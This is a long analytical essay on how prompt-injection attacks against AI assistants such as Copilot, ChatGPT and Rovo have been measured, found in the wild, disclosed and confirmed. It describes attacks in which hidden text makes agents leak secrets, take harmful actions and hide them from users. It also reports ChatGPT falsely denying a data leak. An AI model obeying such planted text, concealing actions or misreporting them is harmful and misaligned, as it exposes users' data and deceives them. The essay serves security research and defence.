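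A video alone is weaker evidence of a flaw because it shows only what appeared on one screen during one recording, which may have followed many failed attempts. A viewer can't tell whether the account used default settings or whether the data on the screen reached an outsider. A video of a single run also doesn't show what the assistant would have done without the planted text.

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney put both harmless and malicious emails through the same summariser and compared the results. The criteria for success were fixed beforehand, so an odd answer couldn't be declared a success after the fact. Gibney works for Forcepoint, which sells data security products. The summariser was a laboratory version without safeguards, so the result doesn't carry over to a commercial assistant.

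News coverage can make a demonstration sound like a crime. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the hackers were Cato's researchers, who had reported the flaws to Microsoft.

### Counting successes

One success shows that an attack is possible, but estimating how often it works takes many trials. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent with a web tool and access to a fictional company's documents, which included a secret about a project. They had the agent summarise a blog post containing hidden instructions, and counted the attack as successful when the secret appeared in their server's log. They repeated the test with many versions of the instructions on a wide range of models.

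The attack succeeded in 72.4 percent of trials on xAI's Grok 4 and 29.1 percent on the next most vulnerable model. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, never leaked the secret. Larger models were not consistently safer. The larger of two Qwen3 models leaked in 28.3 percent of trials and the smaller in 8.2 percent, but the larger of two Hermes 4 models leaked in only 0.1 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for the smaller.

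Rall and colleagues ran each version only once per model, so the 72.4 percent is the share of versions that worked on a single try. It doesn't show how reliably any one version would work again. They also sent the agent straight to the prepared page, which skips the search stage that Chang and colleagues tested in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) used a stricter design. An agent read a web page while under instructions to protect a canary, a secret planted for the test. Its imitation tools only recorded what it tried to send, so nothing could leave the computer. Each trial had two runs, one with a clean page and one with a poisoned one. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the poisoned run, which excludes leaks that would have happened without the attack.

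Ten openly worded kinds of attack all failed on GPT-4o, in 200 trials. Rahman and Kim then took one of the ten and reworded it so that it no longer looked like a request for a secret, although the resulting leak would have been the same. Two of the new wordings worked on GPT-4o in every trial. They repeated the comparison on five other models, with these average success rates:

| Model | Ten openly worded attacks | Reworded attack, all versions |
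|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

The study's headline change, from 0 to 100 percent, is for the two strongest wordings on GPT-4o. The 40 percent is an average over the wordings the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that a different selection would have given a different figure. The same selection gave 40 percent in one run and 32 percent in another. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. The finding most likely to hold for later models is that a perfect score against one list of attacks is weak evidence of resistance to the same attack in other words.

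Rahman and Kim also paraphrased one of the strongest wordings five times. On GPT-4o, the paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent. An attacker would have succeeded 82 percent of the time by trying two of them and 96 percent of the time by trying three.

That 96 percent comes from five paraphrases of a text that already worked. The researchers also wrote 13 new texts based on other ideas, and all of them failed, in 130 trials. An attack would therefore be much harder than the 96 percent suggests for someone without a working example, but much easier than the 200 failures suggest for someone who has seen one. The advantage of seeing a working example is a good reason to publish reports of these flaws without the text.

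Testing with a canary can also make a defence look better than it is. The canary in this study had no legitimate use, so any outgoing message that contained it was a leak, and a filter that blocked such messages could never block a legitimate one. A company's budget figures do have legitimate recipients, so a filter that blocked every message containing them would block some legitimate messages too. Rahman and Kim point out that measuring false alarms properly would require a secret that the assistant is sometimes supposed to send.

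### Low success rates and repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. After 459 attempts, it reaches 99 percent.

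Attempts are seldom fully independent. If an attack works 1 percent of the time because the model's answers vary at random, sending the same email 100 times greatly improves the attacker's chances. But if the attack works every time at one company in 100 and never at the others, resending the email to the same company doesn't help.

Real attacks are somewhere in between. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent for at least one success in 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success would have been practically certain. Attacks presumably failed in some test scenarios however often the attacker tried. But an attacker who learns from each failure can raise *p* along the way, which the formula doesn't account for.

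The same reasoning explains the 3/*n* rule that applied to the traffic classifiers' false alarms, and it limits what a clean record against attacks can prove. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

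because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred failures in a row are therefore compatible with a success rate of 3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made another hundred attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

Rahman and Kim's test of the real ChatGPT illustrates this rule. They used their own account and a canary, put their pages on the public web, and asked ChatGPT to summarise them. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 trials. The rule gives an upper limit of about 6 percent for the leak rate, and the paper's slightly more cautious formula gives 7.4 percent.

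Both limits treat the 48 trials as independent, but the trials used only four wordings, and 40 of the trials used just two of those. Since wording made so much difference on GPT-4o, a fifth wording could have done better. The researchers also checked only ChatGPT's visible replies and didn't connect any accounts.

Still, some of the same wordings had made GPT-4o leak the secret every time when the researchers used the model directly. ChatGPT may have run on another model, or a filter may have caught the text, and Rahman and Kim don't guess which. A success rate measured on a model alone can't be used as the rate for a product built around it.

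### Competitions with prize money

A small research team tends to try the attacks it knows, while competitions pay people with other ideas for attacks that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised with AI developers and government AI institutes in the UK and US. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded.

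The contest had 41 scenarios, such as an agent sorting its user's email. A participant controlled one piece of outside text and had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the action from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Participants saw the models under random names, so a model's reputation couldn't attract or deter them.

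Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable. Attacks on it succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, and participants found a successful attack in every scenario that counted towards the results. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 0.5 percent, but participants found a successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools such as email or shopping functions (4.8 percent) than against those that operated a graphical interface (3.1 percent) or wrote code (2.5 percent).

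For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, even against the most resistant models.

Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to an employee has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as the frequency of real attacks.

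The second half of that claim is certainly right, but "upper bound" needs a qualification because the rates count every attempt, including beginners' first tries and drafts that their writers threw away. An attacker who uses a text that has already worked has different odds. When the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, the attacks worked 2.5 percent of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53 percent on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

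Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, were especially likely to work on others. These 44 attacks succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of those taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company therefore can't assume that an attack written for another vendor's model won't work on its own.

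Newer models have since replaced those in that contest, and its scenarios were simulations. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on "production agent harnesses", the software that runs models as agents in real products. Its results should be closer to what users face, because the tests will include the products' own safeguards.

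### What people plant on the web

Tests cannot show whether anyone attempts these attacks in practice. The public web is the easiest place to look for real attempts because anyone can read it, whereas very few organisations can search other people's email.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Searching for typical injection phrases mostly turned up articles about injections. Google therefore used its Gemini model to filter out passages that fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the rest.

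Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as instructions to change the assistant's tone of voice. Some site owners told assistants what to include in a summary, tried to get their own business recommended, or tried to keep AI systems away. One site lured them to a page that never finished loading. A few texts were meant to steal data or delete files. Google thought most of these came from individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes, and found no significant use of the theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

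The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 texts to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The increase is evidence of growing interest in these attacks, but a weak basis for predicting how fast they will spread.

Forcepoint reported on ten live websites in the same week. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes instructions planted on them to make payments, delete files, or reveal an access key. One specified a payment of $5,000 and the steps for making it. Sewani concludes that in every case an AI agent reads the page and a real action follows. The evidence is the pages' code, though, and doesn't include an agent that obeyed or a payment that went through. The instruction to reveal an access key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking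 contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did find the same text on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted the planted texts. They searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which gave 31,206 matches. After grouping similar cases and reviewing them by hand, they confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for AI systems and discarded the rest, which included tutorials that quote an injection.

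In the web archive itself, they found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The texts had these purposes, and some had more than one:

| Purpose | Confirmed instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
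| Promoting a person, product or source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Thirteen of the texts, fewer than one in a thousand, were written to steal data. Nine were requests for the system's instructions, and the other four were requests for other secrets.

Thousands of the others were defensive. For example, a website may plant a request that only an AI system would answer, to recognise automated visitors. One of Forcepoint's ten cases tells assistants that the copyright owner forbids them to answer, which could equally count as defensive under this classification. The number of injections on the web is therefore a poor measure of the number of attacks.

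Khodayari and colleagues also confirmed that people reuse these texts heavily, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of the instances. This fits Forcepoint's suspicion of shared tools, but people copying a joke from one another would produce the same pattern.

To test whether the texts worked, the researchers sampled 100 different ones and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models did so 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. The success rate was 0.2 percent when the models received the website's complete response, partly because many of those responses were too long for them to process. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

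These were summaries, not tasks for agents with tools, so the 1.6 percent is the success rate for changing a model's output, and stealing data takes further steps.

These scans have a serious weakness because they look for familiar phrases. A search for typical wording would have missed EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned AI. Khodayari and colleagues say their method may also miss texts in other languages, and a site could show its planted text only to AI agents and hide it from the archive. Google's scan left out most social media, and neither scan covered private mailboxes, the entry point for EchoLeak and ReLeak.

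Security companies see more cases in their customers' traffic. *Fooling AI Agents* is by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42 recorded 22 techniques and what it believes is the first observed attempt to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. Both findings suggest that these attacks now come from people seeking gain as well as from pranksters.

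### Looking for a confirmed theft

Planted text leads to data theft only if an assistant reads it, obeys it and sends out data that somebody collects. Published accounts of EchoLeak, Reprompt, CoSnitch and ReLeak report no known victims. However, some people have used prompt injection against systems they didn't own.

The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a real operation in which a hacking group put a prompt injection inside a malicious program. The group wanted to interfere with the AI tools that defenders use to analyse suspicious code, not to take data from an assistant.

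The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from December 2026 in which Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said the prompts were part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop sending them. This confirms that a large company tried to get data out of other people's agents, but not that any agent complied.

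Another case involves a confirmed leak but no known injection. Between July and November 2026, Dragos, an industrial security company, sent about two million prompts containing canaries to widely used AI services. BagheeraAltered (2026), in the newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that outsiders later opened the planted web addresses and used the planted login keys for Amazon's cloud service, which they could not have done without getting hold of the prompts. Dragos attributed the leak to break-ins at providers, companies in AI marketplaces reading customers' prompts without permission, and poor handling of data. Resisting every injection would not have prevented this leak, because the data escaped through the companies that processed it.

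None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a user's data from a deployed assistant by prompt injection. Proofpoint, which sells email security, has seen less of a shift towards attacking AI systems than many security leaders expected. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. This is plausible, since criminals can build a fake login page without knowing how Copilot retrieves email, and no vendor can disable it for everyone overnight.

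The incentive may be changing. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that Proofpoint has seen criminals on closed forums develop injection tools and offer them by subscription. The tools may not work as advertised, since criminals sometimes cheat their customers. But a working tool would spare buyers the hardest part of Rahman and Kim's experiment, finding a text that succeeds.

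Thefts may also have gone unnoticed. In several of the demonstrations, the victim received a normal answer, and the data left through the vendor's own services. When a company that reports a flaw, such as Cato, says it knows of no exploitation, it can speak only for what it can see, and Cato doesn't have Microsoft's logs. Microsoft could search its logs for the requests that each attack would have produced, so a denial based on that search would be much stronger evidence.

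The lack of public cases is still evidence, though it is stronger evidence against a large wave of thefts than against a few careful ones. Suppose that only one theft in ten became public. By the same arithmetic as in the 3/*n* rule, the chance that none had come to light would be about 5 percent after 28 thefts and less than one in 30,000 after 100.

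## Who checks the findings, and how independent they are

Microsoft could search its logs for signs that someone had exploited EchoLeak, but nobody outside the company could check the result. Outsiders also have trouble checking the flaws themselves, because most of what they know about a leak in a commercial assistant comes from the company that found the flaw and the company that sells the assistant.

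### From a private report to a public record

A finder first gets an attack to work on a test account, then sends the vendor a description of it. At this stage only the finder has seen the leak.

The vendor's security staff then triage the report by deciding whether the behaviour counts as a flaw, trying to reproduce it and estimating how serious it is. They can check it better than any outsider because they have the source code and the server logs. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, it may pay the finder, which shows that it accepted the report but not that it agreed with every claim. Once the engineers have fixed the flaw, the finder can try the original attack again. Even if that attack fails, a variant might still work.

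The vendor may then publish a CVE record, and the finder usually publishes a full account. Most people learn how the attack worked from the finder's account, because the CVE record is often a single sentence long.

EchoLeak went through most of these steps. In the timeline Reddy and Gujral compiled, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had begun repairs by April and had a complete fix on its servers in May. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April, which is consistent with this timeline. Both companies published on 11 June, weeks after the fix.

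Fixing a flaw before disclosing it protects users, but it also prevents independent testing. If the flaw is in a program that people install, a sceptical researcher can install the old version and try the attack. Nobody outside Microsoft can install the Copilot of April 2025. The SearchLeak record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", which means the software runs only on the vendor's computers. By the time outsiders learn of a flaw in such software, they no longer have a vulnerable version to test. A vendor could solve this by letting an outside tester try the attack before the fix goes live, but none of the published accounts of these flaws mentions such a test.

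### Finding someone to report to

Some AI vendors have no way to receive security reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. For 96 (36 percent), they found no reporting channel, not even an email address. About 40 percent offered rewards for reports. Only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

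The study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, gave every company equal weight regardless of size. Only 8 percent of the companies that develop models lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of those that sell data science platforms. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accept reports, so the 36 percent mainly concerns less familiar products. A company may also accept reports about AI flaws without mentioning AI in its policy. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

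Where policies did mention AI, the way a finder described a flaw could decide whether the vendor would consider it:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but it makes sense that vendors accept reports of unauthorised data access more consistently than reports of improper model output. EchoLeak could count as either prompt injection or unauthorised data access, and more of these policies would consider it under the second description. A finder who shows that a web page changed an assistant's advice has no stolen data as evidence, so manipulated answers are harder to prove and to get confirmed than data leaks.

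### When a vendor can't reproduce the attack

Five of the vendors in the study excluded some AI reports because the behaviour wasn't reproducible. Meta's policy, for example, used the phrase "cannot consistently be reproduced". Reproducibility is a reasonable requirement for most software, which does the same thing each time it gets the same input, but a language model may follow a planted instruction once and ignore it the next time.

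Because some attacks work only some of the time, a vendor can miss one by testing it too few times. If an attack works one time in ten, staff who try it five times will see nothing 59 percent of the time. They would need 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work, or nine if the attack works three times in ten. A vendor's statement that it couldn't reproduce an attack therefore means little unless it says how many times it tried. A finder's claim that an attack works is similarly weak if it leaves out the number of failures.

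The product may also have changed in the meantime, which may be why Microsoft's researchers couldn't reproduce some earlier reports about planted memories. A new model or filter can stop an attack even if nobody meant it to.

Research on models that anyone can download is much easier to reproduce. Chang and colleagues ran part of their retrieval study on open models, and another team could repeat that part years later with the same files. Nobody will be able to repeat Rahman and Kim's 48 trials on ChatGPT once OpenAI replaces the version they used. The findings that matter most to ordinary users are the hardest to repeat because they are about finished products.

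### Bounties without public records

The security researcher Aonan Guan reported similar flaws in three companies' AI agents that work with code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Each agent read text that an outsider could write, and Guan got each one to reveal login keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the companies responded to the reports.

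Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive credentials. It could, so the company raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid Guan $100 in November. GitHub first dismissed its report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March. Google paid an amount it didn't disclose. Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation, but none of the three published an advisory or issued a CVE.

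A company seldom pays for a report it thinks is wrong, so the payments are good evidence that the flaws were real. But the amounts are a poor measure of how serious the flaws were, since Guan received $100 for one scored 9.4 out of 10.

These flaws needed CVEs more than the ones in Copilot did. Customers build such agents into their own automated work and may keep using an old version for months. Security scanners look for known CVEs, so without them they won't warn those customers. By contrast, Microsoft's CVE records for SearchLeak and CoSnitch cover flaws it had already repaired for everyone, and it describes their purpose as "further transparency". One possible excuse for not issuing CVEs is that an advisory normally names a safe version, which a vendor may not have if its repair only made an injection less likely to succeed. The vendor could still tell customers which version is worse.

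### Who writes a CVE record

Only certain organisations may issue CVE numbers, and large vendors can usually issue them for their own products. Microsoft issued the numbers for EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, wrote the descriptions and chose the scores. Its records are independent of the finders, because Microsoft gains nothing by agreeing with a security company that Copilot had a critical flaw. But because Microsoft wrote the records itself, readers couldn't tell from them whether it had left out an embarrassing detail.

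Besides the score, the records show that Microsoft marked confidence in the CoSnitch report as "confirmed" and the maturity of attack code as "unproven". In CVSS, "unproven" includes flaws for which no attack code is available to others, so the rating is consistent with Varonis having shown the attack working.

CVSS uses these entries to adjust the score. Microsoft made the same choices for SearchLeak, which started at 6.5. The formula multiplies this by 0.91 for unproven attack code, 0.95 for an official fix and 1.00 for a confirmed report:

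$$6.5\times0.91\times0.95\times1.00\approx5.62$$

CVSS always rounds up, so the adjusted score is 5.7. CoSnitch drops from 8.8 to 7.7 in the same way. News reports nearly always give the higher figure, which describes the flaw before the fix.

Both records also state that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft doesn't say in either one how it checked, or whether it had simply heard of no cases.

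### How far the best-known findings have been confirmed

The finder's word is the weakest confirmation of a finding, and the vendor's acknowledgement is considerably stronger. A public record written by the vendor adds less than it may seem to, but it commits the vendor to specific statements that others can quote and compare. Confirmation is strongest when an outsider with no stake in the result reproduces the finding.

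The table includes a leak that let ChatGPT's code sandbox send data out even though OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described it in March, six months before the same company's report on the shared internal service.

| Finding | Finder | Vendor's acknowledgement | Public record | Repetition by an outsider |
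|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 | CVE from Microsoft, score 9.3 | None reported |
| ReLeak | Cato | Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September and November 2026 | Three CVE numbers, two records still unpublished on 5 December | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | Microsoft fixed it by 4 June 2026 | CVE from Microsoft, score 6.5 | None reported |
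| CoSnitch | Varonis | Microsoft fixed it by 18 August 2026 | CVE from Microsoft, score 8.8 | Microsoft credits two other finders |
| Check Point's finding | Check Point | OpenAI fixed it by 20 February 2026 and had already found the cause | No CVE in Check Point's report | None reported |

In all five cases the vendor acknowledged the findings, so there is little reason to doubt that the flaws existed. No independent team has published a replication of any of the five.

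The academic paper on EchoLeak does not independently confirm the attack. Reddy and Gujral, both at George Washington University, have no product to sell, but they based their case study entirely on public material and write in their limitations section that "we did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments." Nearly every row of their timeline cites Aim. They mention "our tests" when introducing a table of defences, but they also call the table theoretical, so its ticks and crosses are best read as predictions. The paper's analysis of the defences is useful, but citing it as a second source for the attack would count Aim's account twice.

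CoSnitch has the strongest evidence of independent confirmation. Microsoft thanks Lior Adar of Varonis, Anshuman Goel of Microsoft and Spandan Pokhrel, who has no listed employer, in three separate entries in its record. Vendors normally list people who worked together in one entry, so these were probably separate reports. If so, three people found the problem separately before it was fixed, which is about as close to replication as a hosted product allows. Microsoft doesn't say in the record whether Goel and Pokhrel found the whole chain or only one of its weak points.

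OpenAI said it had already found the flaw that Check Point reported. If so, two teams found the cause, but this is weaker evidence of the same kind because one team worked for the vendor and OpenAI mentioned its discovery only after Check Point's report. Users could hardly have detected the leak by asking ChatGPT. In Check Point's demonstration, a user asked whether it had sent their medical file anywhere, and it confidently answered no while the data was arriving on the researchers' server.

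News coverage makes a finding look better confirmed than it is. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) is unusually open about this, with a note that the article was "checked against 1 source". Other outlets change the claims slightly as they pass them on:

- Cato said it knew of no affected customers. The summary above Faisal's article turns this into a statement by Microsoft that no customers were affected, which is a stronger claim from a company in a better position to know. The article itself gives Cato's version.
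- The Hacker News (2026) called the Check Point flaw "previously unknown", although Check Point's own report says that OpenAI already knew about it.
- UNU, the United Nations University, wrote that Copilot gave Varonis "the exact steps to bypass its own defenses". Copilot had mentioned the crucial option but described it as no longer working.

### SearchLeak's label and its two scores

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "Critical" but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is "Medium" on the CVSS scale. The label comes from Microsoft's own rating system, so the two don't have to match.

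The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, then added a score of its own. The history of Microsoft's record shows that on 8 June 2026, four days after publication, the database rated the flaw 7.5, or "High". The only difference was whether the victim had to do anything. For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds a number for the damage to a number for how easily an attacker can cause it. Both organisations rated the damage at 3.60. Ease of attack is 2.84 if the victim must act and 3.89 if not:

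$$3.60+2.84=6.44\qquad\qquad 3.60+3.89=7.49$$

Rounded up, these are 6.5 and 7.5.

Microsoft was right on this point, because the victim had to click a link. The database's staff may not have known that. They scored the flaw a week before news of Varonis's findings appeared on 15 June, and Microsoft's one-sentence description doesn't mention a click. They could see that Microsoft had marked the flaw as needing some action by the victim, but not why. The more independent organisation therefore gave the less accurate score, probably because it had less information.

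Press reports of this varied. The Hacker News, in *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026), gave the label and both scores correctly. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explained the disagreement about the click, but attributed the "critical" rating to Varonis. The Next Web denied that the database had given a score of 7.5. The database shows a vendor's score alongside its own, so the writer may have read the wrong one. Varonis's text, as republished by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, introduces the flaw as "critical" without giving the score there. That rating is accurate, but it is the more alarming of the two Microsoft had published.

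Scores from the same vendor aren't always comparable either. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5, partly because only SearchLeak needed a click. If EchoLeak had needed one too, it would have scored 8.2. The remaining 1.7 points of the gap come from Microsoft's judgements that EchoLeak, unlike SearchLeak, could do some damage to the integrity of data and could affect more than the flawed component. Both attacks took email out of Copilot through another Microsoft service, so it isn't obvious why Microsoft judged that only EchoLeak had effects beyond the flawed component.

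### Two reports about Atlassian's Rovo

Rovo is the assistant in Atlassian's software for managing projects and documents. In 2026, two security companies reported different flaws in it and got very different responses.

Varonis found RovoBlast, a one-click flaw in the same class as Reprompt. The company presented the flaw at the DEF CON security conference and published its analysis on 7 August. According to Mascellino, Atlassian has fixed it.

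On 23 May, PromptArmor told Atlassian about a zero-click data leak in Rovo through indirect prompt injection. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the company, but sent nothing more for over two months despite several reminders. PromptArmor published its findings while, by its account, Rovo was still vulnerable.

A case number shows only that Atlassian received the report, so the evidence for this finding is PromptArmor's own account and the server logs it published. Varonis's work makes the finding more plausible, because its team also got company data out of the same product that year and described the product's safeguards against untrusted prompts as "almost non-existent". PromptArmor's finding was the only one of these that outsiders could have tested when they read about it, because nobody had fixed the flaw yet.

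PromptArmor published after two months because Atlassian had stopped replying and there was no sign that waiting longer would lead to a repair. That justifies publishing better than the length of the wait does, since Varonis waited about eight months for Microsoft to fix CoSnitch. Mascellino reports that customers can't completely remove Rovo from Atlassian's software, but they can disconnect other accounts from it and keep sensitive files out of its reach. They would have had little reason to do so without hearing of the flaw. However, PromptArmor explained the attack step by step in a report that attackers could also read, and it could have warned customers with less detail about the method.

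Atlassian's policy gave no reason to expect this. Piao and colleagues had placed the company among just nine "active supporters", the vendors that did most to encourage and explain AI reports. Google and Anthropic, which paid Guan without issuing a CVE, were in the same group. A good policy makes it easier to send a report, but the study didn't measure how vendors handled reports.

### Reports that vendors declined

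Zenity demonstrated attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. It said the vendors had fixed the flaws in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Studio but had marked those in Google's Gemini, Salesforce's Einstein and Cursor as "won't fix".

SecurityWeek then heard from two of the three. Google pointed to its new layered defences, and Salesforce said it had fixed the specific flaw on 11 July, weeks before the presentation. Zenity may have been relying on an old reply, or Salesforce may have fixed the flaw without telling it. Either way, a finder's statement that a vendor has declined to fix a flaw can go out of date without the finder knowing, and nobody else can easily check it.

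Vendors sometimes decline reports for reasons they are willing to defend. Piao and colleagues found seven vendors that excluded certain AI reports because the product was behaving as intended, and eight that cited a lack of demonstrable harm. Google gave a narrower reason for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it. That reason doesn't apply to an email that makes someone else's assistant leak data.

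### Whether to disclose the prompt or the design

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, thinks private reporting is the wrong response to most prompt injections. In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Bargury argues that blocking one malicious prompt fixes nothing, because someone will find another, often on the same day, and that calling the flaw "fixed" gives customers false confidence. Bargury would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, meaning what it can reach and do, since a vendor can correct those. Bargury would treat the prompts themselves like malware, which security companies share publicly, usually as a hash, rather than reporting each sample to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

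The history of these flaws supports the first half of this claim. Microsoft and OpenAI could repair, with some confidence, a relay, a sandbox or a link that ran automatically, whereas the attackers could have rewritten any of their texts in an afternoon.

The comparison with malware is less convincing because prompts have no useful equivalent of a file hash, a short fingerprint that lets a scanner recognise an exact file but doesn't let anyone rebuild it. A prompt's hash would stop matching as soon as an attacker changed a comma, and publishing the prompt itself gives everyone a working attack. Rahman and Kim's results suggest that a working example greatly helps an attacker, and a public collection of prompts would supply many. The collection would also help defenders train filters, but attackers could start using it the day it was published.

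Vendors start from nearly the same premise as Bargury but reach a different conclusion. In a policy quoted by Piao and colleagues, OpenAI said that model security issues didn't suit bug bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly." Google similarly wrote that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" and directed such reports to a separate programme. On this view, a bounty for every successful prompt would fill the queue with variations on one problem that needs long-term research to fix. Anthropic was more optimistic and expanded its bounty to jailbreaks that work across many topics, hoping each report would improve its safeguards.

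Vendors also argue that publishing before a fix is ready exposes customers. Microsoft took 12 to 16 weeks to close two of the ReLeak exits. If Cato had published in July or August, every company that used Copilot would have been exposed during that time and unable to fix the product itself. Bargury could accept this argument, since the exits were mistakes in architecture. The disagreement is mainly about injections that leave the design unchanged.

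Piao and colleagues conclude from the vendors' statements that the companies are selling products they admit they can't completely fix. If so, customers need to know what an assistant can access and where it can send data more than they need to know any particular attack prompt. Researchers who find a flaw can publish that information after it is fixed without giving anyone instructions for an attack, and vendors could publish it before anyone finds a flaw.

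### Finders who sell protection

Nearly everyone who found these problems sells security products or services that worried customers might buy. Simonovich announced ReLeak on a website that offers AI security for employees, applications and agents. Varonis sells data security, and PromptArmor, Zenity and Check Point have comparable businesses.

Their record is nevertheless good. The team that moved from Aim to Cato has found four numbered flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis has found two in Microsoft's assistants, and the vendors also fixed Reprompt and RovoBlast. Microsoft had good reason to reject false reports about its own products, so its agreement is stronger evidence than that of a neutral party who hadn't looked at the code. We can't calculate a success rate from this record, because finders rarely publish reports that vendors rightly rejected.

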